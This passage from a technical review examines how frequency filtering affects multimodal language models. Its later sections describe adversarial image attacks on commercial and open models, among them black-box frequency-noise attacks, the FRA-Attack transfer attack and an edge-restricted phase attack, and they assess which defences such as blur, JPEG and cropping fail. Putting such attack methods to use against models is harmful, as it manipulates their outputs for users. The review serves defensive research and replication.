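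The ablation shows which extra information improves a model that already receives the full image, so it can't show how much accuracy the model would lose if a mask removed the high frequencies from that image.

### Contrast sensitivity

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured which frequencies multimodal models can detect. They used a method from human vision research, in which an experimenter lowers the contrast of a pattern until the observer no longer sees it. Their patterns were random noise filtered to a narrow frequency band, rather than the striped gratings of classic experiments.

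The images were 256 pixels wide and represented 4 degrees of a person's field of view. The highest frequency, 32 cycles per degree, is therefore 128 cycles across the image, the most that 256 pixels can hold. The researchers used 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8 and asked each model whether the image contained a pattern. They phrased the question in 25 ways and showed ten noise images for every combination of frequency, contrast and wording.

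For each frequency, they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at contrast c:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P is 50%, which equals α(ln 2)^(1/β), and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. A model with a threshold of 0.02 therefore has a sensitivity of 50.

Human sensitivity peaks at 4 to 6 cycles per degree, or 16 to 24 waves across these pictures. The eight models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters each, were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies. No model matched people in both the shape of the sensitivity curve and its overall level. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the most human-like curve shape, with a correlation of 0.86, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the least, at 0.31. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest to people in overall sensitivity, but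 its correlation was only 0.54.

These curves may partly reflect how readily a model answers "yes". The formula gives a probability of zero at zero contrast, so it can't describe a model that reports a pattern in a plain grey image, and a tendency to answer "yes" would be mistaken for higher sensitivity to contrast. The InternVL2.5 models' answers also varied a lot with the phrasing of the question, while LLaVA-1.5's were more stable. Some of the phrasings aren't really equivalent, since a person could see noise in an image and still deny that it contained "a design".

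### Filtering the pixels

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also filtered photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet categories, weakening one Fourier band at a time. For InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most when the filter weakened the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. Adding noise to a band reduced accuracy more than removing content from it. The paper plots these results for only two of the eight models, both of which have a clear peak in their sensitivity curves, so the relationship may not hold for the others.

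The researchers adjusted the filter so that every band caused the same pixel error. Coarse patterns hold most of the energy in a photograph. If a coarse band has an energy of 10,000 and a fine band has an energy of 100, an error with an energy of 100 requires reducing the coarse band's amplitude by only a tenth but deleting the fine band completely. The test therefore measures the damage per unit of distortion, whereas a high-frequency mask deletes everything above its cut-off, however little energy is there.

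The adjustment is also unclear. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues write that they equalised the loss of variance and that the pixel error was therefore equal too. The two are equal only if the filter deletes a band entirely. In the example, lowering the picture's variance by 100 requires reducing the strength of the coarse band by only 0.5%, which produces an error energy of 0.25 instead of 100. If they did equalise variance, the coarse bands were distorted much less than the fine ones.

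Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, tested 78 kinds of image corruption on two Qwen3-VL models and LLaVA-OneVision. They used questions from GQA, which has photographs, and CLEVR, which has computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and measured how much each corruption changed the log-probability of the correct answer. High-frequency corruptions changed it least in three of the four runs, each with 500 samples. The paper also cites Usama and colleagues (2025), who found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured low frequencies on corrupted versions of GQA and TextVQA.

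The result suggests that many answers don't depend on the finest patterns, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing them. Bucarelli and colleagues classify a corruption by the spectrum of the pixel changes, so blur, which removes detail, counts as high-frequency along with fine-grained noise, which adds it. Corruptions also differ in strength, so a smaller shift in the answer may reflect a smaller change to the image.

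They explain the result with the model's attention. They treat the attention from the question's words to each image patch as a small picture, and find only 3% to 5% of its energy in the highest frequency band. They then predict a corruption's effect from the overlap between this spectrum and the corruption's own. But the attention map for a GQA photograph has just 12 by 16 patches, so its highest frequencies are coarse compared with those of the pixels, and bands with the same number can describe patterns of very different sizes.

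The question also had a large influence on how much answers shifted when images were corrupted. Answers about fine-grained properties, such as the colour of a cup to the left of a chair, shifted more than answers about whether a cup was present. Padding a question with polite filler reduced the variance of the shifts by 70% to 81% on the 8-billion-parameter models.

Some of that stability may come from how the model phrases its answer. On the short questions, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average log-probability of −6.5 to −17.2, depending on the question type, which corresponds to a probability of at most 0.15% even on clean images. The model may have been more likely to begin its reply another way, and the filler's instruction to answer directly may have changed that. But Bucarelli and colleagues report that the filler also widened the gap between the correct answer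 and its closest rival, so phrasing is unlikely to explain all of the stability.

The evidence is more limited for other tasks. The best evidence on document and chart reading comes from the token filter, which left the pixels unchanged. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* found that blur makes OpenCLIP classifiers rely more on shape. LLaVA-1.5 uses a related CLIP encoder, but reading text is a different task from naming an object. For captioning and object hallucination, the available experiments damage the image with noise or black areas instead of a low-pass filter.

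### Questions that don't need the image

If a filter leaves accuracy unchanged, the model may not have needed the fine detail, or even the image at all. To measure how much models rely on the image, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten datasets, once with the image and once without. The table shows average accuracy for six of the datasets.

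| Dataset | Without image | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% | 77 points |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 75 points |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 28% | 46% | 18 points |
| MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% | 3 points |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) | 41% | 43% | 1 point |

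The exact gains range from 0.012 for MedXpertQA-MM to 0.773 for DocVQA. A filter's effect is easier to compare between datasets as a share of this gain:

share of the image's benefit lost = (A_full − A_filtered) / (A_full − A_none)

where A_full, A_filtered and A_none are the accuracies with the full image, the filtered image and no image. A filter that lowers accuracy by one point destroys about 83% of the image's benefit on MedXpertQA-MM but only 1.3% on DocVQA. When the denominator is this small, the share is also very sensitive to chance, so MedXpertQA-MM is a poor choice for a filtering test.

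A small gain can have more than one cause. On MicroVQA, the models answered more than half of the questions correctly without the picture. On MMMU-Pro, they scored below chance even with the picture. A length limit cut off some answers, which may have contributed to the low scores.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that at least one of the five models was right without the image on 46% of the questions. This overstates how many questions can be answered from text alone. On the multiple-choice questions, the figure was 61%, but five models guessing at random would have reached about 70%. The gains are also approximate, because when given no image, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions, and the comparison leaves those out.

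### Dropping tokens and covering objects

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens after the encoder, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them.

The models do need the image to answer POPE's questions. Without it, LLaVA and the small Qwen model were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing, compared with 94% and 95% normally. Deleting three quarters of the tokens therefore removed only about 7% of the accuracy they gained from the image. Many tokens must carry overlapping information, partly because the encoder's attention has already mixed the patches, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The remaining tokens also come from an image at full sharpness, so the experiment provides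 little evidence about fine detail.

They then damaged the images themselves. One method blackened part of the picture. Another, which they call "blur", mixed the picture with random noise, so it isn't a low-pass filter. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model, with 75% of the area blackened or with a mixture of 75% noise and 25% picture. A-OKVQA asks about photographs and requires general knowledge, and MME is a broad test of multimodal models.

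| Benchmark | Full image | No image | Blackened | Noise | Benefit lost to blackening | Benefit lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 50% | 81% | 60% | 33% | 78% |
| A-OKVQA | 90% | 51% | 72% | 73% | 46% | 44% |
| MME | 92% | 54% | 81% | 81% | 29% | 29% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls disproportionately little. The no-image results make this less convincing for POPE, where heavy noise removed at least 45% of the image's benefit for each of their seven models, and Gemma-3-12B did worse with the noisy image than with no image.

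Their tests on single objects are more persuasive. For each question about an object present in the photograph, they blackened only that object's pixels. On POPE, the seven models still answered that the object was present in 67% to 94% of cases. The black area kept the object's outline, so the models may have recognized it from its coarse shape. In another test, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated. Six models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of cases, presumably because the rest of the scene suggested it.

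A high-frequency mask could easily leave answers like these unchanged. If a mask makes a small baseball glove unrecognisable, a model may still correctly answer that there is a glove by inferring it from a pitcher on a field, without good visual evidence of the glove itself. Lan and colleagues detected such losses of evidence by measuring the margin between the two answers, log p(yes) − log p(no). Covering or replacing the object shrank this margin even when the answer stayed the same.

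The captioning experiments used AMBER, a test that checks which objects a model mentions when it describes a picture. Noise and blackening made the models invent more objects and miss more real ones, but these effects were small compared with that of removing the image.

### Controls for a filtering test

To calculate how much of an image's benefit a mask removes, an experimenter needs to ask the same questions with the unfiltered image and with no image. The choice of "no image" condition matters because a model may respond differently to a missing file, a black square and an unrelated photograph. Ahmed and colleagues tested models with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. Before any corrective training, the models responded as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of these cases. An AI model counted these responses, and a check against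 human judgements showed that it overestimated the rate. Even so, a fluent, detailed answer to a filtered image is weak evidence that the model could still detect what it describes.

For document reading, a particularly good control is to replace the image with a different document of the same type. The model still gets sharp, normal-looking text, but without the answer, so the control shows how well it can answer from the question and document type alone.

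When a model's output is partly random, some answers will change between runs even without a filter, so the experiment needs repeated runs on the unfiltered image. Suppose that, on 500 questions, a mask turns 30 correct answers wrong and 15 wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by 3 points, with a standard error of √45/500, or about 1.3 points. If two unfiltered runs also differ on about 45 questions, only the imbalance between 30 and 15 is evidence that the mask has an effect. Always choosing the most probable word removes this randomness, but the result still depends on the question's wording, so each question should appear in several wordings.

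Experiments should apply the mask after the model's own resizing. They should also include a second filter that removes the same amount of energy from a lower-frequency band, to separate the effect of losing fine detail from that of image damage in general. As with classifiers, fine-tuning a copy of the model on masked images would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the images looking unfamiliar.

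## Tests with adversarial images shown to multimodal models

Most tests of multimodal models with adversarial images used added noise, JPEG compression, blur or cropping instead of a DCT mask.

### Noise in a chosen frequency band

In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested whether noise in a particular frequency band can change a multimodal model's answers. Their main model was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model. In one task it rated how real an image looked from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as "real". In the other it wrote a caption. The images came from five collections of photographs and five of AI-generated pictures.

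The noise was sparse, which means that it changed only some of the Fourier coefficients in the chosen band:

x′ = F⁻¹(F(x) + Δ)

Here F is the Fourier transform and Δ is zero outside the band. The band covered the top 15% of the radial frequency range for realism scores and a ring between 49% and 51% for captions.

The researchers then used the model's answers to guide their black-box attack. In the realism test, they aimed to lower the scores of photographs and raise those of generated pictures. At each step, they made 20 copies of the image with different random noise, asked the model to score each copy, and kept the one whose score was closest to this goal. They repeated this up to five times.

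| Images | Mean score before | Mean score after | Rated real before | Rated real after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 9.18 | 8.48 | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.28 | 5.60 | 89.0% | 71.5% |
| CIFAKE, generated versions of CIFAR-10 | 5.69 | 5.78 | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Generated outdoor scenes | 6.54 | 7.21 | 95.9% | 99.2% |
| Generated fantasy scenes | 2.43 | 2.97 | 14.5% | 20.5% |

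The mean score fell by about 0.7 for both COCO and CIFAR-10, but only the CIFAR-10 photographs lost many "real" ratings, because they started closer to the dividing line. Before the attack, 87% of them scored between 4 and 6, while 91% of the COCO photographs scored above 6. After the attack, the generated CIFAKE pictures had a higher mean score than the real CIFAR-10 photographs. However, Qwen2-VL was poor at telling real images from generated ones even without added noise, rating 96% of the generated outdoor scenes as real.

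This experiment adds fine content to an image, while a high-frequency mask removes it, and a model can be sensitive to one but not the other. In the earlier four-pixel example, adding the alternating pattern lowered the first classifier's margin by 2, but deleting the highest-frequency coefficient from the clean row lowered it by only 0.29.

A mask with a cut-off below 85% of the range would delete almost all of the high-band noise, but also the picture's own finest detail, which may help the model judge realism. Vice and colleagues cite earlier work in which image generators left traces in the high frequencies. A mask could therefore shift the realism score by itself, in either direction, but they didn't test one.

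### How much of the effect comes from selection

Picking the best of many candidates can produce an apparent effect even if the noise does nothing. Suppose a model rates a photograph 9 on 95% of queries and 8 on the other 5%, regardless of the noise. The chance of at least one 8 is 64% in 20 queries (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 99.4% in 100 queries.

An experimenter can check for this by asking about the unchanged image the same number of times and keeping the most extreme answer. If the model always chooses its most probable answer, this control will show no change. Adding one unselected random noise pattern is still a useful second control, because it shows the effect of ordinary noise. Vice and colleagues report neither control.

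These controls matter most for the CIFAR-10 result. If the Fourier transform follows the usual convention, adding noise of size σ to n coefficients changes each pixel by about σ√n divided by the number of pixels. Vice and colleagues set σ to 2.5% of the number of pixels and n to 10% of it. With pixel values from 0 to 255, one step then changes a typical pixel by about 8 in an image 1,024 pixels wide, but by only about 0.25 in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. Rounding to whole numbers would leave about 95% of the CIFAR-10 values unchanged. Several steps add up to more, but it's still surprising that such small changes would have such a large effect.

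The closest thing to a control is a test in which Vice and colleagues swapped the two tasks. They measured realism scores for images with mid-band noise that they had selected for its effect on captions. The mean score for photographs fell from 8.38 to 8.01, compared with 7.76 for high-band noise selected to lower the score. So about 60% of the drop also occurred with noise that had not been selected to lower the score.

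For generated pictures, the mid-band noise left the mean almost unchanged (6.61 compared with 6.59), while the selected high-band noise raised it to 6.87. This fits the researchers' view that high frequencies matter more for realism. But the two kinds of noise also differed in bandwidth and in what the researchers selected them for, so the test can't isolate the effect of frequency.

### Captions and other models

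Vice and colleagues measured how much the attack changed a caption by converting the captions before and after it into CLIP embeddings and calculating the drift, which is one minus their cosine similarity. They aimed for a drift of 0.5, but the averages for Qwen2-VL-7B ranged from only 0.05 on CIFAKE to 0.26 on CIFAR-10, with 0.15 on COCO. On average, captions became about six tokens shorter for COCO photographs and about one token longer for the fantasy scenes, though both changes varied widely between images.

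High-band noise also changed captions, although the researchers had selected it for its effect on realism. It caused an average drift of 0.13 on photographs and 0.09 on generated pictures, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 for the mid-band noise selected to change captions. Some of this drift may be ordinary variation in wording. Measuring the drift between two captions of the same unaltered image would help show how much. Drift also doesn't measure correctness, because two differently worded captions can both be accurate.

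The results for four other models varied widely. BLIP-2 with 6.7 billion parameters rated 78% of the photographs in Flickr30k, another collection, as real before the attack and 23% afterwards. Its average score across all the collections changed by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. Vice and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to influence in this way. However, the larger BLIP-2 gave many images scores near the middle of the scale, where a small shift in score changes the rating, while the smaller one scored most images close to 10. Two models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of this difference in scoring.

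Captions drifted more in the Qwen models than in the BLIP-2 models, probably because BLIP-2 writes very short captions that leave less to change. The smallest Qwen models had 2 and 3 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### JPEG, cropping and blur against a transfer attack

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested low-pass operations as defences against FRA-Attack, their attack on commercial models. FRA-Attack alters a source photograph so that the model describes a different, target photograph. They computed the perturbations on three open CLIP image encoders and transferred them to the commercial models. The images were 224 pixels wide, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

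To score the attack, the researchers asked the commercial model to describe both the attacked image and the target image. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as success.

Three defences were tested on 100 image pairs: JPEG compression at quality 75, Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, and cropping to the central 90% of the image's width and height, then enlarging the result to the original size. Cropping isn't designed as a low-pass filter, so it's a useful comparison.

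| Operation on the attacked image | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| Centre crop | 83% | 59% | 63% |
| Gaussian blur, 0.5 pixels | 29% | 3% | 22% |

The undefended rates come from another experiment in the same paper, apparently on the same 100 pairs. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, the attack succeeded on 76.8%, 44.5% and 50.8%, respectively.

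JPEG compression at quality 75 made almost no difference, probably because the perturbation was so large that much of it survived the rounding, as in the earlier test on OverFeat.

Cropping didn't help either. The attack uses random crops while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation was already fitted to cropped images. Blur was the only operation that clearly worked, and the size of its effect is hard to explain.

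### Why the blur result needs replication

A blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels is very mild. The weights of its 5 by 5 kernel, measured along one axis, are approximately

0.0003, 0.1065, 0.7866, 0.1065, 0.0003

In the finest horizontal pattern, neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, so the blur keeps 0.7866 − 2 × 0.1065 + 2 × 0.0003, or about 57%, of the pattern's strength. It keeps 79% of a horizontal pattern halfway up the frequency range and 94% of one a quarter of the way up. It weakens the finest diagonal pattern the most, keeping 33%.

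If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly over the spectrum, the blur would keep 64% of its L2 norm, which is roughly like lowering the budget from 16/255 to 10/255. Yuan and colleagues measured success at several budgets for the same three models, again on 100 pairs. The average success rate was 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. Interpolating gives about 40% at 10/255, but the average after blurring was only 18%.

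By the same interpolation, 18% corresponds to a budget of about 6/255. The blur would have had to reduce the perturbation to about 37% of its length, which it could do only if nearly all the energy lay close to the finest diagonal pattern. That is very unlikely here, because FRA-Attack deliberately favours coarser patterns. At each step it multiplies the gradient's DCT coefficients by

(1 − r)^1.5

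where r is the distance from the lowest frequency, as a share of the largest possible distance. This soft DCT mask leaves only 16% of the gradient at the finest horizontal frequency. The attack then keeps only the signs of the pixel changes, which restores some high-frequency content, but hardly enough to put nearly all of the energy in one corner of the spectrum.

The estimate is rough because a perturbation computed for a budget of 16/255 and then weakened may do worse than one computed for the smaller budget from the start, and because blur also alters the picture itself. Still, the crop result makes the blur result more puzzling. Enlarging the cropped image from about 202 pixels to 224 requires calculating new pixel values from neighbouring ones. With bilinear interpolation, a common method that takes weighted averages of neighbours, a perturbation with an even spectrum keeps about 67%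 of its length. This is almost the same as with the blur, yet the attack's success didn't fall. Bicubic interpolation would preserve more.

Fine patterns may matter more to the attack than one would expect from their energy. When Yuan and colleagues increased the exponent in the soft mask from 1.5 to 3, which suppresses fine patterns more strongly, average success across six models fell from 69.0% to 53.5%, below the 62.8% they obtained with no gradient mask. So suppressing too much fine content can weaken an attack. It is still unclear why blur would destroy this content but the crop would not.

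The software may also have applied a wider blur than the paper states. A blur of width 0.5 doesn't need a kernel five pixels across, because the outermost weights are each under 0.03% of the total. OpenCV, a widely used image library, defaults to a width of 1.1 pixels for a kernel of this size. A blur that wide keeps only about 27% of the length of an evenly spread perturbation. Nothing in the paper indicates that a wider blur was used, but it would fit the results better than the stated one.

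The gap between JPEG compression and blur on Claude Opus 4.6 is 51 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance, since a success rate of 29% over 100 pairs has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The average similarity ratings also fell sharply, so the 0.5 threshold isn't responsible for the difference either. On GPT-5.4, the average was 0.44 after JPEG compression and 0.08 after blur. The cause of the drop wasn't specific to FRA-Attack, because an older attack, M-Attack-V2, had a success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 of 71% after JPEG compression and 21% after blur.

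Yuan and colleagues don't report results for filtered clean images, so we can't tell how much the blur changed the descriptions for reasons unrelated to the attack. A simple control would be to blur the clean target photograph and compare its description with that of the sharp version. If those two descriptions also had low similarity, the attack might have survived the blur without GPT-4o detecting it in the model's description.

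The published success rate also doesn't measure whether blur restored the right answer, because it depends only on how well the description matches the target photograph. Measuring recovery would require comparing each description with the source photograph too. Describing photographs is also a lenient test of how much blur impairs ordinary use, because reading small text depends more on fine detail.

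A replication should use several blur widths, apply them to clean and attacked images, and measure how much of each perturbation remains. It should also include an attacker who accounts for the blur, for the same reason as in tests on classifiers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the three models in this test, and a filter may affect them differently.

### Swapping phase and amplitude

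Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Forbid Your Attention*, investigated whether the amplitude (strength) or phase (position) of an image's Fourier waves matters more to multimodal models. This differs from separating coarse patterns from fine ones, because every wave, coarse or fine, has both an amplitude and a phase. The same test isn't possible with a DCT, because a DCT coefficient has only a size and a sign.

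One test used adversarial images from three existing attacks, combining the phases of each attacked image with the amplitudes of the clean one, and then the reverse. On four open models, images with attacked phases and clean amplitudes were about as effective as the complete attack, while those with attacked amplitudes and clean phases were much less effective.

They also exchanged phases and amplitudes between two unrelated photographs. The models' answers matched the photograph that supplied the phases in 86% to 89% of cases and the one that supplied the amplitudes in 11% to 14%. These figures add up to 100% for every model, so they seem to exclude answers that matched neither photograph.

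It makes sense that phase has more influence on what a model recognises. Changing the amplitudes strengthens or weakens the waves in a picture but leaves edges roughly where they were. Changing the phases moves the waves relative to one another, so edges can disappear and new shapes can form. The swaps covered the whole spectrum, so they don't show whether the phases of coarse or fine waves matter more. Swapping the phases in one frequency band at a time could answer that.

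### Why structural changes can survive a low-pass filter

A Fourier mask weakens or removes waves but does not change the phase of those that remain, so any changes an attacker has made to the phases of coarse waves survive the mask. The small Gaussian kernel in Yuan and colleagues' test also preserves phase, because it weakens every wave without reversing any.

Liu and colleagues built an attack based on this idea. It restricts the perturbation to the 20% of pixels where the picture's structure is strongest, mainly along edges, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A perturbation's frequency depends on how wide the altered region is and whether neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, so restricting it to edges doesn't make it low-frequency.

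The following figures are for small perturbations added to a long row of pixels, with a filter that deletes the upper half of the frequency range.

| Pixel changes | Energy that survives the filter |
|---|---|
| +8 on one pixel | 50% |
| +8, +8 | 82% |
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 92% |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 8% |

A perturbation along an edge survives this filter to the extent that it forms broad, consistent shapes. For example, the filter removes almost none of a perturbation that brightens a four-pixel-wide strip beside an edge, but it removes nearly all of one that alternates light and dark pixels within the same strip.

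### Frequency filtering on Qwen2-VL

Liu and colleagues tested their attack against several defences on Qwen2-VL, using ImageNet images, and compared it with five older attacks. All six were white-box attacks that tried to make the model produce a particular text. The success rates below use the paper's "exact match" measure, which checks the words of the output against the target. The table includes random image transformations, another of the defences, to show how much protection a general disturbance of the image can give.

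| Attack | No defence | Frequency filtering | Random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 61.8% | 43.7% | 44.2% |
| MF-Att | 66.4% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| CroPA | 68.6% | 53.1% | 54.3% |
| MABA | 76.2% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| VMA | 77.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% |
| *Forbid Your Attention* | 88.3% | 76.2% | 74.8% |

Filtering lowered the new attack's success rate by 12 percentage points and the older attacks' rates by 16 to 19 points. The new attack retained 86% of its original success rate, compared with 71% to 80% for the older attacks. One would expect this difference if the new attack's perturbations had more of their effect at low frequencies, but the paper's comparison of defences doesn't measure that directly.

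Random transformations worked about as well as the filter. The two defences differed by at most 1.4 percentage points for any attack, and the filter did slightly worse against the new attack. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore come from disturbing a finely tuned perturbation rather than from removing particular frequencies. The results table lists the defence only as "frequency filtering", with no cut-off, so the figures can't be matched to a particular DCT mask.

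Some of the undefended rates are probably copying errors. For Qwen2-VL and three other models, the paper reports identical results for the new attack on ImageNet and on DALLE, a different image collection. The same is true of an older attack, MABA, on these four models. Independent tests on different images would be very unlikely to agree to the last decimal place so often. On a third collection, SVIT, the new attack succeeded on 87.9% of images without a defence, so 88.3% is plausible for ImageNet, but the exact drop of 12 points is less certain.

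Another experiment in the paper replaced the Fourier transform inside the attack with a DCT, using the low-frequency band in place of phase and the high-frequency band in place of amplitude. The DCT version still succeeded on 82.4% of images against Qwen2-VL, compared with 88.3% for the Fourier version. The low-frequency band evidently gives an attacker much of the structural information that phase provides, though the two aren't equivalent because high-frequency waves also have phases.

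Filtering had a far smaller effect in these tests than blur had on FRA-Attack. This may be because white-box attacks are often stronger than they need to be, as Niu and colleagues' deletions showed, while transfer attacks usually have less margin. But that can't be the whole explanation, because JPEG compression and cropping barely changed FRA-Attack's success rate or even raised it.

Yuan and colleagues attacked two successors to Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and succeeded on 81% and 78% of image pairs. They used no filter in those tests because they evaluated defences only on the commercial models.

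### Purifying images

Purification is meant to remove a perturbation by reconstructing a cleaner version of the whole image. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-VL, purification lowered APGD's success rate from 61.8% to 48.3% and MF-Att's from 66.4% to 51.9%. These reductions are somewhat smaller than those from frequency filtering.

Purifying jailbreak images, one of the kinds that DE-FIVE tries to detect, should also become less effective as perturbations grow. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *SoK* that defences based on suppressing noise weaken as attackers adapt.
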